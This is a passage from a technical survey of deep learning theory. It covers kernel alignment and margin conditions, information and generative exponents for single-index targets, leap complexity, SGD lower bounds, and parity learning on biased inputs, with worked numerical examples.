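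Arora and colleagues checked the condition on 10,000 images from two classes of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on 10,000 from two classes of CIFAR-10. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and the random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. Training was faster on the true labels than on the random ones, as the formula predicts, and extremely slow on a third set of labels built from the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. When they randomised a growing share of the labels, the bound rose along with the test error. The theorem on training speed requires more than $n^7=10^{28}$ hidden units, but the prediction held for their network, which had 10,000.

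The quantity is less reliable for comparing different kernels on the same labels. For any kernel matrix $K$, $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$ is the smallest norm of any weights that fit the labels exactly. Zhang and colleagues computed it for a linear model on MNIST. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet filter raised it from about 220 to 390 but lowered the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

### A margin between the classes

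For classification, a network doesn't need to output exact values, only to put each example on the correct side of zero. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, build their condition on this. For every possible starting weight vector $z$, choose a push $v(z)$ of length at most 1. (Units with a negative output weight get the opposite push.) The push changes the output on $x$ only if the unit is active there. The condition is that some choice of pushes moves the average output on every example towards its label $y_i=\pm1$ by at least a margin $\gamma>0$:

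$$y_i\;\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[v(z)\cdot x_i\;\mathbf 1[z\cdot x_i>0]\bigr]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for every }i,$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Some positive margin always exists if no two inputs are parallel, but its size depends on the labels. For the two inputs at an angle of 0.1, it is at most 0.70 with equal labels and 0.096 with opposite ones.

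With such a margin, the required width grows only as a power of $\ln n$. The proof of Du and colleagues has to control a whole $n\times n$ matrix, whereas here a single set of pushes has to work for $n$ examples. In a network with $m$ random units, the margin on each example is an average of $m$ independent terms between $-1$ and $1$. The probability that this average falls well short of $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially with $m$, so on the order of $\ln(n)/\gamma^2$ units are enough for all the examples at once. The weights also need to move only a distance of order $1/\gamma$, times logarithms, to bring the loss close to zero, because the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-yf})$, falls exponentially once an example is on the correct side.

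The full theorem requires a width of

$$\frac{65{,}536}{\gamma^8}\Bigl(\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)}+\ln(4/\varepsilon)\Bigr)^2$$

for an average training loss of at most $\varepsilon$, except with probability $3\delta$. For $n=50{,}000$, $\gamma=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, that is about $6\times10^{14}$ units. A thousand times as many examples would raise it by only 24%, but would multiply the $n^6$ in the bound of Du and colleagues by $10^{18}$. The theorem has almost removed the dependence on $n$, though the width is still far beyond anything practical. If the margin holds for the whole distribution and not only the training set, SGD reaches a test error of $\varepsilon$ with about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ examples, up to logarithms.

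Random labels make the margin small. Its square is at most $y^\top Hy/n^2$, which averages $1/(2n)$ over coin-flip labels when the inputs have length 1. The margin is therefore at most $\sqrt{5/n}$ with probability at least 0.9. (Ji and Telgarsky give $1/\sqrt{20n}$, which is too small, because for orthogonal inputs the margin is at least $1/\sqrt{4n}$ whatever the labels.) For 50,000 examples this bound is 0.01, so the factor $1/\gamma^8$ alone is at least $10^{16}$, and the width is again polynomial in $n$.

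### Linearly separable and clustered data

The margin is easy to compute when a flat boundary separates the classes. Suppose some unit vector $u$ satisfies $y\,(u\cdot x)\ge\gamma_0$ for every example. Moving every unit's weights in the direction $u$ then gives $\gamma=\gamma_0/2$, because a random unit is active on a given input with probability $1/2$.

*SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues, 2017) proves that SGD reaches a global minimum of the training loss on linearly separable data, without requiring a wide network. The result is for networks of leaky ReLU units, which keep a small slope $\alpha$ where ReLU is flat. The paper also proves a bound on test error that doesn't depend on the size of the network.

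An argument like the classical one for the perceptron, an early linear classifier, shows why training ends. Suppose the network has $k$ units with fixed output weights $\pm1/\sqrt k$, the inputs have length 1, and the loss stops correcting an example once $y f(x)\ge1$. Every correction moves the weights by at least $\eta\alpha\gamma_0$ along one fixed direction, because no unit has slope zero. The length of the whole weight vector grows only like the square root of the number of corrections, and progress along one direction can't exceed that length, so the corrections must stop. With weights that start near zero, a step size of 1, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma_0=0.1$, there are at most about 30,000 corrections, whatever the width or the number of examples. A linear classifier would also solve this task, so the theorem shows only that the extra capacity does no harm.

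Clustered data can have a much more complicated boundary between classes. *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (Li and Liang, 2018) counts the balls needed to cover all the inputs, where the radius of the balls is at most the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels. If $\ell$ balls are enough, SGD reaches a test error of $\varepsilon$ with a number of hidden units polynomial in $\ell$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

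If 1,000 points form ten tight, well-separated clusters and each cluster has a single label, ten balls are enough to cover them. If the same points are labeled at random within each cluster, the radius has to shrink to the smallest distance between points with opposite labels, and many more balls are needed. For photographs the number of balls is probably enormous, since it grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data.

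### A kernel that changes during training

All of these conditions can be checked on a dataset before training. The matrix $H$ for 50,000 images has 2.5 billion entries, which take up about 20 gigabytes, and a large workstation can compute $y^\top H^{-1}y$. Finding the largest margin is a convex problem, and a simple greedy search gives an upper limit on the number of balls. Conditions that assume an unknown target network or a hidden hierarchy are much harder to check.

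The eigenvalue and margin conditions, however, describe the kernel at the start of training, so they don't account for structure that a network finds by learning features. The noisy 2-XOR problem, which Ji and Telgarsky use as an example, shows this limitation. The first two coordinates of the input are $(\pm1,0)$ for label $+1$ and $(0,\pm1)$ for label $-1$, the other $d-2$ are random signs, and a common factor scales the input to length 1. The margin is at least $1/(60d)$, so a kernel method can learn the task from about $d^2$ examples, and a lower bound by Colin Wei and colleagues shows that this kernel can't do it with substantially fewer. For $d=1{,}000$, that is on the order of a million examples. A learner that first searched for the two relevant coordinates would need a number of examples that grows only like $\ln d$.

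To see whether training improves the kernel, researchers measure its alignment with the labels as the weights move. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use

$$\frac{y^\top Ky}{\|y\|^2\,\|K\|_F},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. For the two inputs at an angle of 0.1, the alignment is almost exactly 1 with equal labels and 0.019 with opposite ones. Jiang and colleagues trained a four-layer fully connected network and a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The alignment rose in both, and it ended higher with larger step sizes, even though they stopped every run at about the same loss. A normalised version of $y^\top K^{-1}y$ fell as the labels shifted towards the leading eigenvectors. The kernel at the start can therefore make a task look harder than it is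 for the network that training produces.

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) lists several studies from 2019 to 2021 in which alignment also increased. In grokking, a network fits its training set long before it does well on new examples. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes how the alignment of the last layer's kernel rises during grokking as the network leaves the lazy regime.

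The effect isn't always large. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) varied the amount of distinct training data for fully connected and convolutional networks and found that label alignment barely changed, while other changes in the kernel seemed to matter more. Unlike the earlier conditions, alignment measured after training depends on the step size and the architecture as well as the data, and nobody can compute it without training the network first.

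## How hard a target is when the inputs have no structure

On the noisy 2-XOR problem, a fixed kernel needs about $d^2$ examples, while a learner that first found the two relevant coordinates would need far fewer. Whether gradient descent can find the relevant directions, and how quickly, depends on the target. To isolate that dependence, theorists use isotropic inputs, which are vectors of either $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers or $d$ fair coin flips of $\pm1$. These inputs don't indicate which directions matter, so any difference in difficulty between two problems comes from their targets.

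The simplest targets are single-index models, $y=g(u\cdot x)$, where $u$ is an unknown direction of length 1 and $g$ is the link function. The label depends on the input only through the projection $z=u\cdot x$. With Gaussian inputs, $z$ is a standard Gaussian for every $u$. According to Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, about $d$ examples would be enough to find $u$ with unlimited computing time. Gradient methods can need many more.

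### The information exponent

Hermite polynomials split a link function into parts of increasing degree. The first four are

$$\mathrm{He}_1=z,\quad \mathrm{He}_2=z^2-1,\quad \mathrm{He}_3=z^3-3z,\quad \mathrm{He}_4=z^4-6z^2+3.$$

If $z$ is a standard Gaussian, any $g$ with finite variance can be written as a constant plus a sum of terms $c_k\mathrm{He}_k(z)$, where $\mathrm{He}_k$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $k\ge1$. The product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero, and the square of $\mathrm{He}_k$ averages to $k!$, so $c_k=\mathbb{E}[g(z)\,\mathrm{He}_k(z)]/k!$. The information exponent of $g$ is the lowest degree $k\ge1$ for which $c_k$ is not zero.

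The target $g(z)=z^3-3z$ has information exponent 3, because its average product with $z$ is $\mathbb{E}[z^4]-3\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]=3-3=0$ and its average product with $z^2-1$ is zero since $g$ is odd. The cube $z^3=\mathrm{He}_3+3\,\mathrm{He}_1$ has exponent 1, and subtracting $3z$ removes the part of it that is easiest to find.

### Why the search starts slowly

Suppose the model is $\mathrm{He}_3(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ has length 1, and let $m=w\cdot u$ be the overlap of $w$ with the true direction $u$. The average of $\mathrm{He}_k(w\cdot x)\,\mathrm{He}_k(u\cdot x)$ is $k!\,m^k$, so the mean squared error is $12(1-m^3)$. A random starting direction has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.03 for $d=1{,}000$. The error there is within about 0.003% of its value at zero overlap, and its slope in $m$ has magnitude $36m^2$, a thousand times smaller than near the solution.

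For a general exponent $k$, the slope at the start is proportional to $m^{k-1}$. A rough calculation shows how long online SGD, which uses each example once, takes to escape when $k\ge2$:

1. Each step of size $\eta$ adds a vector of length about $\eta\sqrt d$ to $w$, almost all of it in irrelevant directions. Scaling $w$ back to length 1 then reduces the overlap by about $\eta^2d\,m$.
2. The signal raises the overlap by about $\eta\,m^{k-1}$ per step. This exceeds the reduction only if $\eta$ is below about $m^{k-2}/d$, which is $d^{-k/2}$ at the start.
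3. At that step size, doubling the initial overlap takes about $m/(\eta\,m^{k-1})=d^{k-1}$ steps. For $k\ge3$ the growth then accelerates, so the first doubling accounts for much of the total time.

Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath proved in 2021 that online SGD succeeds with about $d^{\max(k-1,1)}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, and fails with substantially fewer. For the target $z^3-3z$ in $d=1{,}000$ dimensions, it needs about a million examples at a step size of about $0.00003$, and the loss hardly changes for most of the run.

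### Changing the labels

The information exponent describes the labels as they are. If the learner cubes each label first, the average product with $z$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[(z^3-3z)^3z]=\mathbb{E}[z^{10}-9z^8+27z^6-27z^4]=945-945+405-81=324.$$

The average of $y^3x$ over the examples is therefore $324u$ plus noise, and the signal $324u$ points in the unknown direction. Cubing the labels is inefficient because a few very large ones dominate the average, so the signal matches the noise only at about $110d$ examples. Replacing labels above 2 by $+1$, labels below $-2$ by $-1$ and all others by 0 is more efficient, because $z^3-3z$ exceeds 2 only when $z$ exceeds 2 and falls below $-2$ only when $z$ does. The signal then matches the noise at about $4d$ examples, or 4,000 for $d=1{,}000$.

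Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. Equivalently, it is the lowest $k\ge1$ for which the average of $\mathrm{He}_k(z)$ over inputs with the same label is nonzero for some labels. It is 1 for $z^3-3z$. For any non-constant polynomial it is at most 2, and it equals 2 exactly when the polynomial is even, because $z$ and $-z$ then have the same label and no transformation of the labels can tell them apart.

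A generative exponent above 2 requires an exact cancellation. The function $z^2e^{-z^2}$, for example, has exponent 4. Every positive label below the maximum comes from two values of $|z|$, one below 1 and one above. Given the label, their probabilities under the Gaussian distribution are proportional to $1/|z^2-1|$. The average of $z^2-1$ among inputs with the same label is therefore exactly zero, so no transformation of the labels can make them correlate with $z^2-1$. Replacing $e^{-z^2}$ with $e^{-1.1z^2}$ breaks the cancellation and lowers the exponent to 2.

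Damian and colleagues prove that when a target has generative exponent $k^\star$, a statistical query method needs at least about $d^{k^\star/2}$ examples to succeed with polynomially many queries. They also give an efficient algorithm that needs about $d^{\max(k^\star/2,1)}$ examples.

### How training can transform the labels by itself

Nobody cubes the labels in ordinary training, and the gradient of the squared error contains the label only as a factor $y$. That description holds for one step on a fresh example. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, show what changes when a second step reuses the same example. Consider one unit $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ that starts at $w=0$, and keep only the part of the gradient that contains the label. The first step gives $w=\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,y\,x$. The second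 step then adds

$$\eta\,y\,\sigma'\bigl(\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,\|x\|^2\,y\bigr)\,x,$$

so the label has passed through $\sigma'$. Since $\|x\|^2$ is close to $d$, a step size of $c/d$ makes the argument about $c\,\sigma'(0)\,y$. For a tanh unit and small $c$, the addition is roughly $\eta(y-c^2y^3)x$. With the target $z^3-3z$, the first term averages to zero and the second to a multiple of $u$.

Lee and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can learn any single-index polynomial in this way from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. For a general generative exponent, their bound is $d^{\max(k^\star-1,1)}$. In an experiment on $z^3-3z$, a network of 1,024 ReLU units reached a low test error after 16,384 steps of gradient descent on the same batch of roughly $d$ examples. Online SGD had not found the direction after about $d^2$ examples. The experiment is closer to practice than the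 theorem, whose proof trains the layers one after the other and uses specially chosen activations.

Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (*Repetita Iuvant*, 2024) independently reached a similar result. Their method takes two consecutive steps on each example and can find the relevant direction of any polynomial target from about $d\log^2 d$ examples. They point out that some existing optimizers, such as sharpness-aware minimization, already take this kind of double step.

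Reuse helps only if the first of the two steps is large enough, since the $y^3$ term above vanishes as $c$ goes to zero. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) analyzes a method that updates the output weight first, with step size $\eta$, and then the hidden weights on the same example. The hidden-weight update then contains $\eta y^2$. For $z^3-3z$, the squared label has information exponent 2, because $\mathbb{E}[y^2(z^2-1)]=36$. The method then needs, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of $d^2$ and $d/\eta^2$ examples. With $d=1{,}000$, that is a million examples for any step size below about $0.03$, 100,000 for $\eta=0.1$ and about 1,000 for $\eta=1$. The need for large steps may be why the best guarantees for gradient flow, which reuses all the data but takes infinitely small steps, still depend on the information exponent.

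Changing the loss can have the same effect. With the absolute error $|f(x)-y|$, when the network's output is near zero, the gradient depends on each label only through its sign. For $z^3-3z$, the product of that sign and $z$ averages $-0.44$, so the signal has exponent 1 even with fresh examples.

For targets with a generative exponent above 2, reusing examples still leaves a gap to the lower bound. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, close it with a method that also averages gradients over random perturbations of the weights. Their experiments on $z^2e^{-z^2}$ agree with the predicted $d^2$ examples. For $d=1{,}000$, with constants and logarithms left out, the predictions for several targets are:

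| Target | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Online SGD | SGD with reused batches | Best statistical query method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $z^3$ | 1 | 1 | $10^3$ | $10^3$ | $10^3$ |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | 1 | $10^6$ | $10^3$ | $10^3$ |
| $z^4-6z^2+3$ | 4 | 2 | $10^9$ | $10^3$ | $10^3$ |
| $z^2e^{-z^2}$ | 4 | 4 | $10^9$ | $10^9$ | $10^6$ |

A kernel method needs about $d^p$ examples to learn a polynomial of degree $p$, which is $10^9$ for both cubics, whatever their exponents. Only the last target is hard for every method in the table. How hard the middle two are depends on the training method as well as the target.

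### Leap complexity

A multi-index model depends on a few unknown directions instead of one. With $\pm1$ inputs, the simplest case is a target that uses only a few of the $d$ coordinates, written $z_1, z_2$ and so on. The learner doesn't know which coordinates these are.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the difficulty of such targets by their leap complexity. Any target of this kind is a weighted sum of products of coordinates. Build it up by adding one product at a time, and count how many coordinates each product contains that no earlier product did. The largest of these counts is the leap of that order, and the leap complexity is the smallest leap over all orders. Their conjecture is that online SGD needs about $d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps. At $d=100$ this gives:

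| Target | New coordinates, in the best order | Leap | Predicted steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | $10^2$ |
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 4 | 4 | $10^6$ |
| $z_1+z_1z_2z_3+z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6z_7$ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | $10^6$ |
| $z_1+z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6z_7$ | 1, 6 | 6 | $10^{10}$ |

The first two targets depend on the same four coordinates and have the same degree, so a kernel method needs on the order of $d^4=10^8$ examples for either. A network, however, benefits from the extra terms in the longer sum. Each hidden weight starts at about $1/\sqrt d=0.1$. For the single product $z_1z_2z_3z_4$, the gradient on the weight $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2w_3w_4$, which is about 0.001, and the other three weights have similarly small gradients. For the longer sum, the term $z_1$ gives $w_1$ a gradient that doesn't shrink as $d$ grows. Once $w_1$ is large, the term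 $z_1z_2$ does the same for $w_2$, and so on. In the last two rows of the table, adding the intermediate product $z_1z_2z_3$ makes the target ten thousand times easier to learn, even though it adds a term.

The loss during training has the shape of a staircase. Abbe and colleagues trained 300 sigmoid units at $d=100$ on

$$z_1+z_1z_2\cdots z_5+z_1z_2\cdots z_9+z_1z_2\cdots z_{14},$$

where the successive products bring in 1, 4, 4 and 5 new coordinates. The network fitted them one after another, in roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps. Between the drops the loss stayed flat while the weights searched for the next group of coordinates near a saddle. Someone who stopped the run on a plateau could easily conclude that training had finished.

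With Gaussian inputs, a factor $\mathrm{He}_k$ in a new coordinate counts $k$ times toward the leap, so the leap of $\mathrm{He}_3(z_1)$ is 3, the same as its information exponent. The information exponent describes only the first escape, while the leap covers the whole training run.

The conjecture covers fully connected networks of any depth and all but a negligible set of targets. Abbe and colleagues prove a narrower result. They assume Gaussian inputs and a target that is a sum of nested products, in which every leap is at least 2 and the relevant directions are coordinates of the input. The network has two layers and a smooth activation, and they train the hidden layer first, with a projection that keeps its weights bounded. They derive the lengths of the separate plateaus only if the leaps increase and the step size changes during training, though the experiment above used a constant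 step size. On $\pm1$ inputs, they also prove that correlational statistical query methods need on the order of $d^{\text{leap}}$ queries, which is the same power of $d$ as the conjectured total computation when the leap is at least 2.

A second conjecture in the paper was that SGD with reused data needs $d^{\max(\text{leap}/2,1)}$ examples, which would be about 32,000 for $z^3-3z$ at $d=1{,}000$. Lee and colleagues disproved it with a method that needs only about $d$ examples, up to logarithms, for every polynomial. Reusing data doesn't help when the target is a product of $\pm1$ coordinates, because the labels take only two values and any transformation of them is linear. Arnaboldi and colleagues therefore list these sparse parities among the targets that remain hard.

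### Merged staircases

The theory is firmer for targets of leap 1. A target has the merged-staircase property if its products can be ordered so that each brings in at most one new coordinate. The target $z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ qualifies, because the linear terms bring in the four coordinates one at a time and the product then adds none. The target $z_1+z_1z_2+z_3z_4$ doesn't, because $z_3z_4$ brings in two at once. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) shows that, in a regime where the hidden weights move freely, this property is necessary for a wide two-layer network to learn the target from a number of examples proportional to $d$, and sufficient for almost all choices of coefficients.

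The target $z_1+z_2+z_1z_3+z_2z_4$ shows why the word "almost" is needed. It has the property, but swapping $z_1$ with $z_2$ and $z_3$ with $z_4$ leaves it unchanged. In high dimension, the starting weights on the relevant coordinates are practically zero, so training gives $z_1$ and $z_2$ the same weights, and likewise $z_3$ and $z_4$. The network then can't represent $z_1z_3+z_2z_4$ without also adding $z_1z_4+z_2z_3$, and its mean squared error stays at 1 or more, a quarter of the target's variance. Changing the coefficient of $z_1$ to 1.1 removes the symmetry.

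### Lower bounds for ordinary SGD

Most of the lower bounds so far concern noise that an adversary chooses, or versions of SGD that keep the weights on a sphere and take tiny steps. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove bounds for standard SGD on one fresh example per step. A hidden unit's weight vector after $T$ steps is

$$w_T=w_0-\eta\sum_{t=1}^T a_t\,x_t,$$

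where the number $a_t$ depends on the example and the current network. If the $a_t$ were constants, this would be a random walk with no preferred direction, and its overlap with $u$ would stay near $1/\sqrt d$. The proof shows that the overlap stays about as small when the $a_t$ depend on the data. It needs the average gradient to be tiny and requires that no rare example produces a gradient far larger than the typical one.

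The bound is again about $d^{\max(k-1,1)}$ steps, but it holds for step sizes up to about $1/\sqrt d$ instead of $d^{-k/2}$. For $k=3$ and $d=1{,}000$, these limits are about 0.03 and 0.00003. The bound extends to targets that depend on several directions. For example, a product of $p$ smooth, bounded functions with average zero, each applied to its own direction, takes about $d^{p-1}$ steps to learn. For deep networks, the bound assumes that the input dimension is much larger than the width of the first layer and that the gradients remain well behaved.

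The bound assumes that the labels are bounded, so it covers $z^2e^{-z^2}$ but not $z^3-3z$. It also assumes the loss $-y f(x)$, for which the label enters each gradient only as a factor, so it doesn't conflict with the gains from reusing examples or using other losses.

Barzilai and Shamir also study the periodic target $\sin(u\cdot x)$ when $u$ has length $\sqrt d$. Once $d$ is large enough, the loss of a two-layer network hardly changes for $e^{d^{1/3}}$ steps. At $d=1{,}000$ that is about 22,000 steps, fewer than many ordinary training runs take. The proof allows any exponent below $1/2$ in place of $1/3$, and an exponent of $1/2$ would give about $5\times10^{13}$ steps at the same $d$.

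### One pass against the full batch

Label transformations can't improve on exponent 2 for an even link function such as $z^2$, and online SGD needs about $d\log d$ examples there. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, ask whether using all the data at every step removes the logarithm. With the loss $-yf(x)$ and weights on the unit sphere, gradient flow on $z^2$ converges to the leading eigenvector of

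$$A=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_ix_i^\top.$$

On average, $A$ has eigenvalue 6 along $u$ and 2 in every other direction. But the largest of $n$ labels is about $2\ln n$, and the example with that label contributes an eigenvalue of about $4d\ln n/n$ along its own input. When $n$ is below roughly $\frac23 d\ln n$, this contribution exceeds 6, and the flow ends up aligned with that outlier's input instead of $u$. Kovačević and colleagues prove that with far fewer than $d\log d$ examples the final overlap with $u$ goes to zero, so using the full batch gives no advantage.

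If the link function levels off for large $z$, no single example can dominate. The same flow then finds a direction that overlaps with $u$ from on the order of $d$ examples, while one-pass SGD still needs $d\log d$. The $\log d$ factor saved is about 7 at $d=1{,}000$ and 14 at $d=1{,}000{,}000$. This is small next to the thousandfold gain for $z^3-3z$, but transforming the labels can't produce it. With the squared error and a small starting point, full-batch gradient descent also provably recovers $u$, up to its sign, in on the order of $\log d$ steps.

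### Noise

Exponents above 2 may matter little in practice. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, argue that, apart from parities, functions with a generative exponent above 2 are typically finely tuned, and small changes make them easy to learn. One such change is from $e^{-z^2}$ to $e^{-1.1z^2}$. A link function without symmetry typically has exponent 1 and an even one has exponent 2, and in both cases a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough.

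The constant in front of $d$ can still be very large when the labels are noisy. Suppose $y=\sqrt\lambda\,g(z)+\xi$, where $g$ is even, $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\lambda$ is small. The noise sensitivity exponent $\beta$ is the smallest power for which $\mathbb{E}[g(z)^\beta(z^2-1)]$ is not zero. For $g=z^2$, $\beta=1$. For $g=\mathrm{He}_4$, $\beta=2$ because $\mathbb{E}[g(z)(z^2-1)]=0$ and $\mathbb{E}[g(z)^2(z^2-1)]=192$.

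The best algorithm in a broad class of iterative methods needs a multiple of $d/\lambda^\beta$ examples, although on the order of $d/\lambda$ contain enough information. For $\mathrm{He}_4$ and $\lambda=0.01$, these are $10{,}000d$ and $100d$, ignoring constants. The learner has to use the square of the label to find $u$. The useful part of $y^2$ has size $\lambda$ rather than $\sqrt\lambda$, so the number of examples needed grows as $1/\lambda^2$. Defilippis and colleagues find that every polynomial of degree below 20 has $\beta\le2$.

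### The geometry of the target network

If the target is itself a small network, the arrangement of its weight vectors can matter as much as its activation. The single ReLU unit $\max(0,z_1)$ has an average product of $\frac12$ with $z_1$, so its information exponent is 1. Two units that point in opposite directions add up to $|z_1|$, which is even and has exponent 2. Now take eight units that add up to

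$$|z_1|+|z_2|-\left|\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}\right|-\left|\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}\right|.$$

The degree-two parts of the first pair add up to a multiple of $z_1^2+z_2^2-2$. The second pair gives the same multiple, because its directions are the first two rotated by 45 degrees, so the degree-two parts cancel and the exponent is 4. By the rule $d^{k-1}$, online SGD would need on the order of $10^9$ examples at $d=1{,}000$ for the eight units and 1,000 for the single unit. Squaring the labels brings the exponent back to 2, because the squared labels tend to be larger when $(z_1,z_2)$ is far from the origin.

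Squared labels identify only the plane, though, not the directions within it. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (Ren and Lee, 2025) shows how a network can find the space first and the directions later. Its targets are sums $\sum_{k=1}^P g(v_k\cdot x)$ over $P$ perpendicular directions, where $g$ has a degree-two part and further parts of degree $L>2$ and higher. The degree-two parts add up to a multiple of $\|\Pi x\|^2 - P$, where $\Pi x$ is the input's projection onto the relevant space. Any other set of $P$ perpendicular directions in that space would give the same sum, so these terms identify the space but none of the $v_k$.

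Once the weights lie mostly in the relevant space, training searches for the directions in $P$ dimensions instead of $d$, and the terms of degree $L$ complete the search. Online SGD needs about $dP^{L-1}$ examples in total. If the degree-two part were missing, the known bound would be about $Pd^{L-1}$. For $d=1{,}000$, $P=10$ and $L=4$, these are $10^6$ and $10^{10}$. An exponent of 2 does not by itself guarantee that training finds the directions, nor does it give the right number of examples. The theorem assumes that the directions are perpendicular and that the network's activation equals $g$.

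Adding directions also makes a target harder to learn. In $\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\sum_{k=1}^p g(w_k\cdot x)$, a learner looking for one direction has to treat the other $p-1$ terms as noise. Defilippis and colleagues derive that, for even $g$, efficient algorithms need a multiple of $dp^\beta$ examples to separate the directions, although about $dp$ examples contain enough information to do so. With $g=\mathrm{He}_4$ and 100 directions, the ratio of these two numbers is again about 100.

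### How few directions are "a few"?

Nearly all of these results hold the number of relevant directions, $P$, constant while $d$ grows, which hides any cost that depends on $P$ alone. That cost can be large, because an arbitrary function of 30 coordinates with values $\pm1$ takes about a billion entries to list. Abbe and colleagues give an example of what this can hide:

$$z_1+2z_2+3z_3+\dots+Pz_P+\prod_{i\in G}z_i,$$

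where $G$ is a fixed subset of the coordinates. Its leap is 1, because the linear terms introduce all the coordinates one at a time and the product adds none. A network can locate the $P$ coordinates quickly, but it still has to fit a parity over $G$, which may be very hard when $G$ is large.

Whether a target has few relevant directions is testable. If it depends on $P$ directions, its gradient with respect to the input always lies in the space they span. The $d\times d$ matrix

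$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top\bigr]$$

then has at most $P$ non-zero eigenvalues. For a trained network, one can compute this matrix and count the eigenvalues that are not negligible.

Simple visual tasks can depend equally on every input direction. Suppose the target is the brightness of the brightest pixel in an image of 784 independent, identically distributed pixels. The gradient is 1 at the brightest pixel and 0 elsewhere, and each pixel is the brightest equally often, so all 784 eigenvalues of the gradient's average outer product with itself equal $1/784$. The same difficulty arises whenever an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Yet the maximum is easy to compute with a tree of two-input comparisons, a form of compositional sparsity that the theory of few directions leaves out.

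Similarly, in the random hierarchy model of Cagnetta and colleagues, the label generally depends on every symbol of the input, so $P$ grows with the input length, but deep convolutional networks learn this target from a polynomial number of examples. A target can therefore be learnable even if it depends on more than a few directions.

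## Input distributions that make a hard target learnable

Gradient descent fails to learn a product of ten unknown coordinates when the coordinates are fair coin flips, but it can easily learn the same product when the coins are biased.

### Parity on biased coordinates

Let the label $y$ be the product of $k=10$ unknown coordinates of an input with $d=100$ coordinates. Every coordinate is $\pm1$, independent of the others, and has mean $m$, so it equals $+1$ with probability $(1+m)/2$. The ten relevant coordinates have the same distribution as the other 90, so the inputs alone don't reveal which ten matter.

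The average label is $m^{10}$. Multiplying the label by a relevant coordinate $x_i$ removes that coordinate from the product, because $x_i^2=1$, so the average of $x_iy$ is $m^9$. The covariance is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[x_iy]-\mathbb{E}[x_i]\,\mathbb{E}[y]=m^9-m\cdot m^{10}=m^9(1-m^2).$$

An irrelevant coordinate is independent of the label, so its covariance with the label is zero. The last column below gives the number of examples needed for a relevant coordinate's covariance to be five times the sampling error.

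| Mean $m$ | Covariance with the label | Examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.0015 | 8.7 million |
| 0.9 | 0.074 | 770 |

At $m=0.9$, 5% of the coordinates are $-1$. When the label is $-1$, exactly one of the ten relevant coordinates is $-1$ with 97% probability, so the relevant coordinates are $-1$ noticeably more often in these examples than in the others.

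The bias also lowers the leap complexity from 10 to 1. Writing each relevant coordinate as $m+(x_i-m)$ and multiplying out gives 1,024 terms, ten of which contain a single coordinate, with coefficient $m^9$. A learner can therefore find the coordinates one at a time. For a parity of $k$ coordinates, the covariance is largest at $m=\sqrt{(k-1)/(k+1)}$, where it is about $0.74/k$. This maximum shrinks only as $1/k$, whereas the covariance at a fixed bias shrinks exponentially in $k$.

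A network that finds the relevant coordinates by training on biased inputs can still have high error on uniform ones. At $m=0.9$, only about one biased example in 1,000 has four or more $-1$s among those coordinates, compared with 83% of uniform inputs. A network trained only on biased examples has almost no evidence about the right answer for those inputs.

### Mixed inputs and curricula

A mixture of biased and uniform examples can supply both kinds of information. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) studied datasets in which a small fraction $\rho$ of the examples are sparse (they have few $-1$s) and the rest are uniform. They compared ordinary training, which draws random batches from the whole dataset, with a curriculum that starts with the sparse examples and then uses the whole dataset. The sparse examples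 can be selected by counting the $-1$s in each input, without knowing the target.

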